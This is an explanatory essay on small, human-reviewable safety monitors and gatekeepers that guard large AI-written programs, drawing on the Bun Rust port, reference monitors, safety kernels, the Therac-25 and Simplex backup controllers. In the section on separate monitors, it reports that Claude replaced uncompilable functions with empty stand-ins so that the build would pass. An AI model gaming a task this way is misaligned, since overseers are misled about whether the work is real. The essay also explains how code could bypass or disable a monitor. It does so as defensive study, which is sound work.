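# Small, Human-Reviewable Safety Monitors for Large AI-Written Software

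## What is proposed, and why machine-written code raises the question

A safety monitor is a separate program that observes another program while it runs and can block, change or replace what that program does. Railway signalling and nuclear reactors have long had devices of this kind. One proposal for keeping AI-written software safe is for people to write a small monitor, perhaps a thousand lines long, read every line of it, and place it between a much larger AI-written program and anything that program could harm. Nobody then has to read the large program in full, but people must get the monitor right and make sure the large program cannot bypass it.

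Monitors are proposed because AI systems now write code far faster than people can read it. In most software companies, a second programmer reads each change before it enters the product, but this works only if people can read code about as fast as it is written. A monitor is one of several responses, and it combines well with some of the others. Engineers can also run the large program in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and devices it can reach. They can try to prove mathematically that the code is correct, or have other AI systems read the code and watch it run.

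### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool that programmers use to run JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. It is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he had Claude translate the whole program from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026. About 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel at the busiest times, and the peak rate was about 1,300 lines a minute. The change that entered Bun's main version added 1,009,272 lines, an average of about 64 lines a minute, day and night, so a person trying to keep up would have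 had to read more than a line every second without sleeping.

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He spent hours on a translation guide, tried three files before the other 1,445, had other copies of Claude review every change, and read much of the result himself. The new version also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. The port still broke 19 things that Sumner knows of, all since fixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was running on the new Bun by mid-June, and the stable release followed on August 20 (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

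The Bun port was close to the best case for machine-written code. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an outside account in a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely says the port depended on a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it would work. The port could also be compared with the original program, which isn't possible for new software. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a new product that his team at OpenAI built over five months without writing any of its code by hand. InfoQ (2026) gives its size as roughly a million lines. OpenAI's coding system, Codex, wrote both the program and its tests. Bun's tests existed before the port and could expose departures from the old behaviour, but tests written by the same AI system as the code may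 repeat that system's misunderstandings.

Such a program also keeps changing after somebody has read it. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who has become critical of the project, reports that an automated account, "robobun", saved 15,800 changes in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner. Somebody who had just finished reading all of Bun would have to start again. A monitor must be reread only when its own code or rules change, or when the large program gains a new way to act on the world.

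Bun is an extreme case, but some large AI developers say that machines now write most of their new code. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) said that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the autumn before, and that engineers approve this code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 to Claude. These are the companies' own figures, and both companies sell AI coding tools. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that its records trace to Claude, but Google's announcement gives no method. Pichai has since called his number "like meaningless", saying that AI now influences every part of the code his engineers touch (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the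 share for the industry as a whole. A study in the journal *Science*, which Fortune (2026) summarised in January, found that AI wrote about 29% of the American Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The case for a monitor is that fewer and fewer people can vouch for the code from having read it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck in its own work, and "approved by engineers" can mean anything from a line-by-line reading to a glance at the test results. A monitor would be useful even if machine-written code is better than human code, which it may well be. Pichai says that engineers had to reverse a third fewer changes in the four weeks after Google gave them its new Argon model, though Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that four weeks of figures cannot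 show how much of the drop is due to AI.

### A payments service and its monitor

In an invented example, a company collects money from online shoppers and pays it out to shops. AI systems wrote its payments service, which has grown to a million lines of code. The service receives orders, converts currencies, works out fees, handles refunds, and decides whom to pay and how much. The company's bank carries out a transfer only if the instruction bears a digital signature, a string of characters that nobody can feasibly compute without a certain secret key.

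The large program does not have the key. The only copy sits inside a monitor of about 1,000 lines, which runs on a separate machine and which employees of the company wrote and reviewed. To get money out, the large program sends the monitor a request with the payee, the amount and the order number. The monitor then applies four rules:

- The payee must be on a list that a person has approved.
- No single transfer may exceed €10,000.
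- The day's transfers together may not exceed €500,000.
- No order number may appear twice.

If the request satisfies all four, the monitor signs the transfer and sends it to the bank. Otherwise it refuses and records the refusal.

An effect is anything a program does that changes the world outside it, such as a transfer, a disk write, or a command to a motor. The monitor in this example is a gatekeeper, meaning that every dangerous action must pass through it and only the monitor can carry the action out.

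The four rules are a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, but they cover very little of what the program does. A full specification of the payments service would have to define what the company owes to whom after every combination of sale, refund, fee and exchange rate, and might run to hundreds of pages. The monitor's rules can be short because they define only some things that must never happen, and most doubts about them come from this same limitation.

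### Why the monitor has to be small and separate

Much of the reasoning goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The paper deals with shared computers, where one user's programs must not read or damage another's files. It lists eight design principles, three of which apply almost unchanged to safety monitors for AI-written software.

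Under their principle of economy of mechanism, designers should keep the protecting part as simple and small as possible. People tend to notice a fault in ordinary software because something they try to do fails. A fault in a protection mechanism lets through something it should have stopped, but in normal use nobody tries the forbidden thing, so the fault can go unnoticed for years. Normal use therefore does little to reveal such faults, and somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which people can only do if it is small.

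Least privilege means that every program should have only the powers its job requires. The payments service needs to work out transfers but not sign them, so it gets no key. Complete mediation means that every dangerous action must pass through the monitor. If an engineer has left a spare copy of the key in a configuration file that the large program can read, complete mediation fails, because that program can sign transfers itself, however well the monitor's 1,000 lines are written.

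These principles describe how to build a monitor but not what its rules should be. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with who may do what. But the payments service is allowed to request transfers, and the hard part is telling a good transfer from a bad one.

The 1,000 lines in the example are only part of the trusted base, which is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. The trusted base also includes the operating system, the compiler that turned those lines into machine instructions, the processor, the list of approved payees and the bank's own signature check. An ordinary operating system alone has millions of lines. The claim that people have read the safety-critical code is therefore true only of the part they wrote for the monitor, and monitor designs differ a good deal in how much unread code they depend on.

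A function inside the payments service that checks the four rules before each transfer would not count as an independent monitor. It would be easier to build than a separate monitor, and many programs contain similar checks that catch real mistakes. Bun's history illustrates why such checks are not independent.

One is shared memory. In its last Zig version, the Bun team fixed a bug that let network code write outside the memory set aside for it. In a payments program, such a write could overwrite the transfer limit. Rust prevents most of these errors, but about 4% of the new Bun code is in blocks where the compiler relaxes its guarantees.

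The AI system that edits the large program can also edit the check. During the port, Sumner told Claude to get all the parts of Bun to compile, and Claude began replacing the functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, and Claude stopped within hours. If a function called "check transfer limit" were replaced in the same way, the program would still compile but the function would no longer check the limit.

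A check can also appear in the source code but be missing from the released program. One line of the old Bun code added a file to an internal list and checked that it was in the expected place. The Rust line looked nearly identical, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version users receive, so the step that added the file was left out too. The development version ran correctly. This was one of the 19 regressions, and it did limited harm, breaking a convenience feature for web developers. But a reader comparing the two lines side by side could easily have missed the error.

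If any line of a million-line program can disable the check, bypass it or overwrite its numbers, the whole program belongs to the trusted base, and people again have more code to review than they can read. Running the check in a separate process, with its own memory and a key that the large program lacks, justifies leaving that program out of the trusted base.

### What a monitor can do when it finds a breach

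Monitors differ in their powers, and each added power brings its own requirement. The weakest kind only records. A record of wrong transfers helps the bank if it can still reverse them, and it helps the engineers who repair the fault, but it doesn't stop the money from leaving. A monitor that warns depends on a person to see the message, believe it and act in time. At the Bun port's peak rate, someone who looked away for twenty minutes would have missed 26,000 lines of new code, and a payments service can make many transfers in that time.

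To block an action, the monitor must intercept it and decide whether to allow it before it happens. To replace an action, the monitor must also have a better one to substitute. A drone about to leave its permitted area would fall if the monitor only refused its motor commands. The monitor can instead hand over to a backup controller, a simple, trusted program that takes control when the large program nears an unsafe state. Replacement works poorly for payments. A monitor that cut a €14,000 transfer to €10,000 would enforce its limit but leave a shop's bill only partly paid.

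Shutting the whole system down is the bluntest power a monitor can have, and often the easiest to write correctly. It works where the system has a safe state, such as stopped or switched off, in which it can do no harm. A lathe is safe when switched off, but an aircraft in flight has no such state. The payments service nearly has one, since no money can be misdirected while it is stopped, but the delay may harm shops that need the payout to cover Friday's wages.

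### One layer among several

Few engineers would rely on a monitor alone. They usually practise defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In a typical water-cooled power reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel, with control and emergency systems alongside. Chemical plants similarly rely first on the ordinary control system, then on alarms, then on an automatic shutdown, and finally on relief valves and walls that hold a spill.

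In the best-known picture of this idea, from the psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese and its holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. In Reason's account, the holes also open, close and move as staff change, equipment ages or somebody switches off an alarm that rings too often. For AI-written software, the slices might be tests, review by other AI systems, a sandbox and a monitor.

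A monitor is attractive because it could make undetected failures much rarer. Suppose a dangerous transfer gets past the tests and reviews one time in a hundred, and past the monitor one time in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, it gets past both one time in a hundred thousand. The estimate depends on that independence, which is one of four points on which people who have thought about monitors disagree.

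They disagree about which dangers a short set of rules can catch. A transfer of €9,000 to an approved shop passes all four rules whether or not the company owes the shop anything. The daily ceiling limits the loss, which may be enough when the harm is financial. It is less clear what the rules would be for harms that nobody can express as a ceiling or a list.

They disagree about joint failure. Suppose that an ambiguous page in the bank's manual leads both the AI system and the company's employees to write amounts in cents, which the bank reads as euros. A refund of €90 goes out as €9,000, and the monitor signs it because it reads the figure as €90. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or misunderstanding defeats two safeguards at once. A second program doesn't protect against this if both programs contain the same mistake.

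Whether people can reliably check the monitor is also disputed. A thousand lines are few enough to read, but a reviewer can read them all and still miss a mistake. The monitor may also grow as sales staff ask for exceptions.

Somebody also has to write the monitor, maintain it and take responsibility for the payments it blocks. In the week before Christmas, the shops' legitimate takings might exceed €500,000 a day, and the monitor would then hold back legitimate payments. Each of those is a false alarm, meaning that the monitor blocks or reports something harmless. After enough false alarms, the company will be tempted to raise the ceiling or give the large program its own key.

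## A gatekeeper that must approve every dangerous action

The case for a gatekeeper depends on what the large program can do, whatever its code contains. As long as the bank accepts only signed transfers and only the gatekeeper can sign them, no bug or deliberately planted trap in the payments service can move money without the gatekeeper's approval.

Engineers have used this argument since the 1970s, first to keep military secrets apart on shared computers and later to prevent injuries and collisions.

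### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports what a panel of specialists thought this would take. Users could write and run their own programs, so the panel assumed that one user was hostile and would write whatever program best broke the protection. Nobody could inspect all those programs in advance. A company whose AI systems write more code than its staff can read is in a similar position, although AI-written code can do damage without hostile intent.

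The panel recommended what Anderson calls a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list amounts to a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

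- It must always be invoked.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof because a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must also be invoked every time. Anderson argues that if it is not invoked for some group of programs, those programs become part of the protection, and they too must be tamper-proof and fully analysed. In the same way, the payments service would join the trusted base if it held a spare key. The mechanism must be small enough to analyse fully, because nobody can certify it without knowing that it works correctly in every case. Hiring people to attack the system could not give that assurance. Anderson points out that no known team of attackers had yet failed, and that even if one did, the owner would still not know whether the system was secure.

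Anderson then applied these requirements to a real system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

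The Air Force plan's remedy was close to today's proposal for AI-written software. A manufacturer could hide a "trap door" anywhere in a large operating system, so the plan put the security functions in one or a few modules, which fully cleared people would write in a secure environment. The panel also warned that owners had little chance of adding security to a system whose designers had not planned for it.

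Anderson's concept assumes that the system knows who each user is, that the hardware works, and that nobody can physically access the machine. Like Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, the table covers only who may use what, not whether a permitted use is sensible.

### From secrecy to safety

A safety kernel applies the same idea to software that controls machinery. The kernel is a small component that enforces the safety rules, and engineers make no assumptions about the rest of the software. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) lists four proposals of this kind, the earliest by Nancy Leveson and colleagues in 1983.

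In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) concluded that a kernel can rigorously rule out certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not. A fault of omission is a failure to do something it should. A gatekeeper on a train's doors can stop them from opening while the train is moving, but it can't make sure that they open at the station, because the large program might never send a command for it to approve.

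Ammann restates Rushby's result as two conditions. One is that the rule must refer only to things under the kernel's control. A rule about the dose a patient receives is no use to a kernel that can neither measure nor set the dose. The other condition has a formula:

∀α ∈ op\* : P(α)

*op* stands for the operations that software inside or outside the kernel can perform, *op\** for all sequences of them, *α* for any one of those sequences, and *P* for the safety rule. The formula says that the rule holds whatever operations are performed, in whatever order. It does not depend on how the large program works, so if engineers can show that it holds, a new version of that program cannot make it false unless the new version adds operations.

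Ammann's example is a traffic-light controller. By 1994 the source code for one could exceed ten megabytes, but the main safety rules were short. If two directions conflict, at least one must be red. A light must stay yellow for a set time before it turns red, and a light can turn green only after the conflicting lights have been red for a set time.

Traffic lights already had a separate hardware unit that monitored the lamps and switched them to a safe flashing state if something went wrong. Because one design had to suit every junction, the unit enforced a single minimum delay of 2.6 seconds between one direction losing its green and the next gaining it. If a junction needed six seconds, four of yellow and two of red, a faulty controller that waited only five would still pass the hardware unit's check. A kernel inside the controller would have that junction's timings and could block the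 change. The hardware unit would catch a short circuit that lit two conflicting greens after the controller had issued correct commands, so Ammann wanted both. The kernel can apply finer rules because it has more information, but someone has to get that information right for every junction.

Ammann also separates safety from function. A minimum time for the green light is part of function, and a controller that kept every light red all day would never break the safety rule about conflicting directions. The work demonstrates feasibility with a mathematical specification and a sketch of the code. It includes no accident figures.

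*A Safety Kernel Architecture*, by Wika and Knight at the University of Virginia, developed the idea using a neurosurgical device as an example. They argue that engineers can verify a small kernel more easily than a large body of application software. Wika's longer report, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, claims only that a kernel addresses part of the problem of building dependable software, which fits Rushby's restriction to faults of commission.

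A related arrangement went into service on the railways. An interlocking is equipment that prevents signals and points (the movable rails at a junction) from sending two trains onto the same track. Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic one, Elektra, in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes its two channels, which engineers deliberately designed differently. One channel works out how to set the signals and points. The other, called a safety bag, checks those commands against the safety rules before they take effect. In January 2002 Alcatel delivered an Elektra system with 188 points for the marshalling yard at Wels (Progressive Railroading, *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system*, 2002). The company called it the largest electronic interlocking operating in Austria.

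Elektra shows that a checking channel can keep up with a busy railway yard. The railways had a great advantage over most owners of AI-written software, because they had spent more than a century working out which combinations of signals and points are dangerous.

### The same bug in two radiation machines

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how it killed two patients in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. One part of the program had already read the old entry and was setting the magnets for it, which took about eight seconds. Another part moved the turntable in the beam's path to match the new entry. The program apparently had no check that the two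 settings agreed, so it displayed "beam ready".

The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The patient died five months later. On April 11 the same operator made and corrected the same mistake with another patient, who died within three weeks.

An older model, the Therac-20, shared some of this software. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. After he heard about Tyler, he experimented with the students' odd ways of editing entries and found that the same bug was responsible. On the Therac-20, however, independent hardware circuits monitored the electron beam and kept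 it from turning on in this condition, so the bug put no patient in danger. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware interlocks when it designed the Therac-25, and relied largely on software instead.

The same mistake killed people on the Therac-25 but only blew fuses on the Therac-20, where separate circuits protected against that hazard. Outside a laboratory, evidence for a separate gatekeeper rarely comes much closer to a controlled comparison, although the machines also differed in other ways. Because the Therac-20's protection consisted of electrical circuits, not a program, the comparison supports separating the safeguard from the large program more directly than it supports writing the safeguard as software.

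An interlock shut off the Therac-25's beam in these accidents, but only after about 0.3 seconds, when the patient had already received the overdose. A gatekeeper has to decide before the beam starts. The Therac-20 also shows that a safeguard can hide the fault it protects against. Its fuses had been blowing ever since the Chicago centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced the blown fuses to the software until people had died elsewhere. A gatekeeper's recorded refusals can warn of faults in the large program, but only if somebody investigates them.

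Leveson and Turner also caution that the Therac-25 was unusual, because most computer-related accidents up to then had come from mistaken or incomplete requirements rather than from errors in the code. If the designers of a gatekeeper overlook the same hazard as the designers of the large program, the gatekeeper will approve actions that lead to it.

### A driver monitor that people built and measured

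A driver is the part of an operating system that runs one device, such as a disk or a network card. In 2008, drivers made up more than half the code in the core of many operating systems, and their bug rate was up to seven times that of the other code there. They ran with the operating system's full powers, and most still do, which makes them part of the trusted base of everything on the computer. That year, in *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism*, Williams, Reynolds and colleagues at Cornell University ran drivers for a sound card, a network card and several USB devices as ordinary programs without those powers, and put a monitor between each driver and its device.

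The monitor's rules come from a short specification of the device, which lists the states the device can be in and the commands allowed in each. The specification can also limit rates, such as how many times a second the device may interrupt the processor. If the driver sends a command the specification does not allow, the monitor blocks it, and the operating system stops the driver and resets the device. Williams and colleagues estimate that somebody who knows the specification language, and has the manufacturer's documents and a working driver, needs one to five days to write a specification. Because the specification describes the device and not the driver, it stays valid when the driver changes.

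To imitate faulty or malicious drivers, the team randomly altered about one in every 16,384 operations between the network driver and its card. When commands passed through the monitor with no rules applied, the 31st run damaged the card so badly that neither of the computer's two operating systems could start it again, and the team bought another. With the rules on, they made 1,200 runs and report no such damage. They also wrote drivers that attacked the computer by flooding it with interrupts or by making the card read and write memory that belonged to other programs. The monitor caught all of these attacks.

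A single ruined card is weak evidence of how often failures happen, but it shows that a few wrong commands can do damage that a restart can't repair. The monitor also stopped some harmless commands, because it refuses anything the specification does not list.

The extra work was noticeable, though the network card still received data as fast as with a fully trusted driver and lost some speed only when sending small packets. Handling one sound card interrupt took 46.9 millionths of a second, compared with 8.5 for the same driver inside the operating system's core. While the computer played a video over the network, the monitored drivers used about two and a half times as much processor time. For USB disks, one check in five took 190 millionths of a second or more, which the team thought was probably too slow for the faster generation of USB without further optimisation.

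The monitor's rules cover what is safe for the computer and the device, but not whether the driver does what the user asked. For example, a driver could pass every check even if it saved a letter in the wrong place on the disk and overwrote somebody's photographs.

### Checking each command against the request behind it

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a gatekeeper that would catch that mistake. It is meant for drivers that a language model writes afresh for each computer. The paper assumes that such a driver may contain harmful behaviour that no test triggers, and may give false information about anything. The driver therefore gets no access to the device. It works out which actions to take, and a fixed, handwritten gatekeeper, which the paper calls a mediator, carries them out.

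Suppose the operating system needs to write the contents of a memory area, B, to blocks 100 through 107 of a disk. A block is a small, numbered section of the disk.

1. The operating system gives the request to the gatekeeper, which keeps it and passes the job to the driver.
2. The driver observes. It asks the gatekeeper which slots in the disk's queue of commands are free and which memory the disk may read. With the answer comes a token that the driver cannot forge. The token belongs to this request and this state of the queue, and it expires.
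3. The driver proposes one complete command and hands in its token. No other message from the driver can lead to an effect.
4. The gatekeeper validates the proposal, under a lock that prevents other commands from changing anything in the meantime. It checks that the token is still good and uses it up, whatever the decision. It then works out the operation, the block number, the length and the memory area from the request it has kept, and compares them with the proposal. Only the queue slot is the driver's choice, and it must be one of the free ones.
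5. If everything matches, the gatekeeper commits the command by sending it to the disk itself. It reads the disk's answer, records it and reports back to the operating system. If anything differs, it rejects the proposal and the disk receives nothing.

In their example, the driver proposes to write eight blocks from B starting at block 200 instead of block 100. Nearly every existing safeguard would allow this. Many computers have a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but B is the right memory and the unit doesn't receive block numbers. A monitor like the one Williams and colleagues built would allow the write because block 200 is legal. Tests might never have covered that address. The gatekeeper compares the command with the original request, which it holds, and rejects the command before the data in block 200 is lost.

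The comparison is easy because a disk command contains everything the gatekeeper needs. Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this kind of checking, and contrast the driver with a lower gatekeeper between a file system and the disk. That gatekeeper would receive only writes to individual blocks, after the file system had broken up an instruction such as "create a folder".

- Legibility means that the gatekeeper can tell from a single effect which operation it belongs to. A disk command is labelled as a read or a write. A change to the block that lists a folder's contents might be part of creating something, deleting it or renaming it.
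- Spec-input observability means that the gatekeeper can see everything its rule depends on. Whether somebody may create a folder depends on that person's permissions, which no longer accompany the data once it has become block writes.
- Correlatability means that the gatekeeper can group effects into operations and put them in order, even when many run at once. One disk command is one operation, but block writes from several operations arrive mixed together and unlabelled.
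- Completeness means that every change to the outside world passes through the gatekeeper. Memory that the driver and the operating system can both write to would be a way around it, so a sandbox has to close that route.
- Outcome enumerability means that the device can return only results that are on a known list. For a disk write there are three: success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, and a write that stopped partway.
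- Explicit durability means that making data permanent is a separate command that the gatekeeper can check. A disk can report success for data that would not survive a power cut.

Legibility, observability and correlatability depend on where the gatekeeper sits. If engineers put it too low, they have to reconstruct the missing information by rebuilding much of the large program inside it. With effort, they can provide completeness, a closed list of outcomes and explicit durability wherever it sits.

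Hu and colleagues say that if all six conditions hold, such a gatekeeper should guarantee "committed-trace safety": at every moment, the effects so far form the beginning of some sequence that the specification allows. The guarantee also requires a correct specification, a correct program to interpret it, trustworthy code for sending commands to the device, commits that happen strictly one at a time, and a clear account of what a crash can do. Even then, a hostile driver can prevent progress by proposing nothing, or can always choose the worst option the rules allow. The guarantee also doesn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of commands, or mistakes in the specification, which the gatekeeper would enforce as written.

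Hu and colleagues call their work a position paper, and so far they have no implementation, measurements or formal proof. They do not claim that their trusted base is smaller than that of a driver that has been proved correct. The gatekeeper needs its own record of the device's state, its own specification and a compiler for that specification. They see an advantage when the driver is rewritten, because a proof covers only one version and each new version needs a new proof, while the gatekeeper and its specification stay the same.

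That advantage is real when an AI system rewrites a program every week, but it would shrink if each rewrite also needed new rules. Hu and colleagues say that a gatekeeper is in the wrong place if it grows along with the program it guards, and they concede that even drivers may fail this test. The 2008 monitor shows that people can build something similar with tolerable overhead, though it had weaker rules and guarded simpler devices than today's.

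### The payments gatekeeper in a dozen lines

The four rules of the payments monitor fit into a short piece of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program:

```
on request (payee, amount, order):
    take the lock
    if payee is not in approved_payees:    refuse
    if amount <= 0 or amount > 10,000:     refuse
    if paid_today + amount > 500,000:      refuse
    if order is in orders_paid:            refuse
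    add order to orders_paid
    add amount to paid_today
    save both to disk
    sign (payee, amount, order) and send to the bank
    release the lock

refuse: record the request and the reason, release the lock, stop
```

Most of the 1,000 lines would handle the network, the signature, the disk and the bank's message format, and reviewers would have to read those lines too.

Suppose the company has paid out €212,600 so far today, and the payments service requests a transfer of €1,240 to a bookshop for order 7731. The bookshop is on the approved list, and the amount is above zero and below €10,000. The day's total would rise to €213,840, well under the ceiling, and order 7731 has not appeared before. The gatekeeper records the order and the new total, signs the transfer and sends it.

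A minute later, a network fault drops the gatekeeper's reply, and the payments service sends the same request again. The payee and the amount are still fine, and the total would be €215,080. But order 7731 is now in the list of paid orders, so the gatekeeper refuses the request and the bookshop is paid only once. This works even if the payments service has an undiscovered bug in how it handles lost replies.

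Even a dozen lines of code contain details that the plain-English rules leave out. For example, the rule "No single transfer may exceed €10,000" permits a transfer of minus €400,000. The bank would presumably reject it, but the gatekeeper would already have subtracted €400,000 from the day's total, allowing another €400,000 in transfers that day. The code therefore checks for amounts of zero or less.

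The lock handles requests that arrive at the same time. Without it, two copies of order 7731 could both pass the last test before either was on the list. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a Chinese security company, tested this danger in a small model of a transfer system. Each approval in the model covers one exact transfer and works once. In each of 100 trials, they tried to use a single approval 32 times at once, and exactly one attempt succeeded. Their program keeps its records only in memory, and they don't claim that it blocks other routes to the money.

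The gatekeeper also has to save the order as paid before it sends the transfer. If the power fails between the two steps, the bookshop's money is late and somebody has to compare the records with the bank statement. If the gatekeeper sent the transfer first, a power failure before it saved the order could lead it to pay the bookshop twice. When the bank doesn't respond, the transfer may still have gone through, so the gatekeeper has to leave the order marked as paid until a person finds out whether it did.

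Anderson's requirements apply to the data as well as the code. The payments service must not be able to change the list of approved payees. If the company lets the service add new shops to the list automatically to save staff time, the rule about payees won't stop any payments. The date used for "today" must also come from a clock that the service cannot set.

In one respect these rules are weaker than the check that Hu and colleagues propose. They establish that a transfer is permitted, as the 2008 monitor does for device commands, but not that it is the transfer somebody asked for. To catch a payout of €90 that has turned into €9,000, the gatekeeper would need its own copy of what lies behind the transfer. The bank could send it a record of the money that shoppers paid in for each order, and one more line would refuse any payout larger than the sum received:

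```
    if amount > received[order]:           refuse
```

The record must come straight from the bank. If it passed through the payments service, the gatekeeper would only be comparing one of the service's figures with another. The extra line also depends on the code that reads the bank's files and stores a figure for every order, so the company's reviewers would have to check all of that code.

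## A backup program that takes over near the edge of safety

A gatekeeper can stop a transfer by refusing it, but a car heading for a wall won't stop unless something brakes it. Control engineers therefore pair the large program with a backup controller. The large program can run freely as long as the backup could still take over and keep the machine safe. Engineers have to verify the backup and the monitor that switches between the two, but not the large program.

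### Sha's Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued for this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), he explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly, but cannot prove the same of a much faster and more complicated one. They can still use the fast program. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correctly sorted, whatever method the fast program uses.

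Sorting is an easy case because checking the answer takes much less work than producing it. When a program controls a machine, there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. In Sha's design, the monitor checks only the state that the command would put the machine in. If the backup could still recover from that state, the monitor gives the command "the benefit of doubt" and accepts it. Otherwise it rejects the command.

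The architecture has four elements:

- The advanced controller is the large program, which nobody has verified.
- The backup controller is simple, and engineers have verified it.
- The switching logic is the monitor. It decides at each step which controller's command reaches the machine.
- The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A state consists of the machine's position, its speed and anything else that affects what it can do next.

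In symbols, let *x* be the present state, *u* the large program's command, and *w* a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Let *f(x, u, w)* be the state one step later, *S* the set of states that the safety rule permits, and *R* the recoverable region, which lies inside *S*. The monitor then applies this condition:

carry out *u* only if *f(x, u, w)* ∈ *R* for every possible *w*; otherwise carry out the backup's command

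Checking only whether the next state is in *S* would be simpler, but it isn't enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car is still in *S* because it hasn't hit anything, but it is not in *R* because no brakes can stop it in time.

If the machine starts in *R*, the condition keeps it there. Every command the monitor accepts leads to a state in *R*, and the backup's commands never take the machine out of *R*, by the definition of that region. As with Ammann's traffic-light kernel, the argument doesn't depend on how the large program works, so it still holds when that program changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof gets no harder as the program grows.

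Sha lists three things engineers still have to verify. Faults in the large program must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switching software, the backup must run in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, but it also had a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

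### How early the backup has to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall, and the backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². The car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

But a monitor that takes over at 40 metres may be too late, because it checks the car only at intervals. Suppose it decides every 0.1 seconds, and the large program can accelerate the car by up to 3 m/s² in between. The monitor has to allow for the worst case:

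1. Before the next decision, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.209 metres.
4. The total is 43.224 metres.

The backup therefore has to take over about 43.2 metres before the wall. For a distance *d*, speed *v*, decision period *T*, worst-case acceleration *a* and braking rate *b*, the large program may keep control only if

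*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*

Suppose the monitor used the 40-metre figure and the car was 41 metres from the wall. The monitor would let the large program continue, and a tenth of a second later the car could be 38.985 metres away at 20.3 m/s. Even if the backup then braked fully, the car would hit the wall at about 17 km/h. A monitor that checked only whether the car would touch the wall in the next step could leave the large program in control until the car was 2.1 metres away, and the car would then hit the wall at about 73 km/h.

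A better backup gives the large program more freedom. If the backup could brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would have to take over at a distance of 84.4 metres from the wall. Slower decisions also require an earlier takeover. With the original brakes and half a second between decisions, the distance is 56.6 metres.

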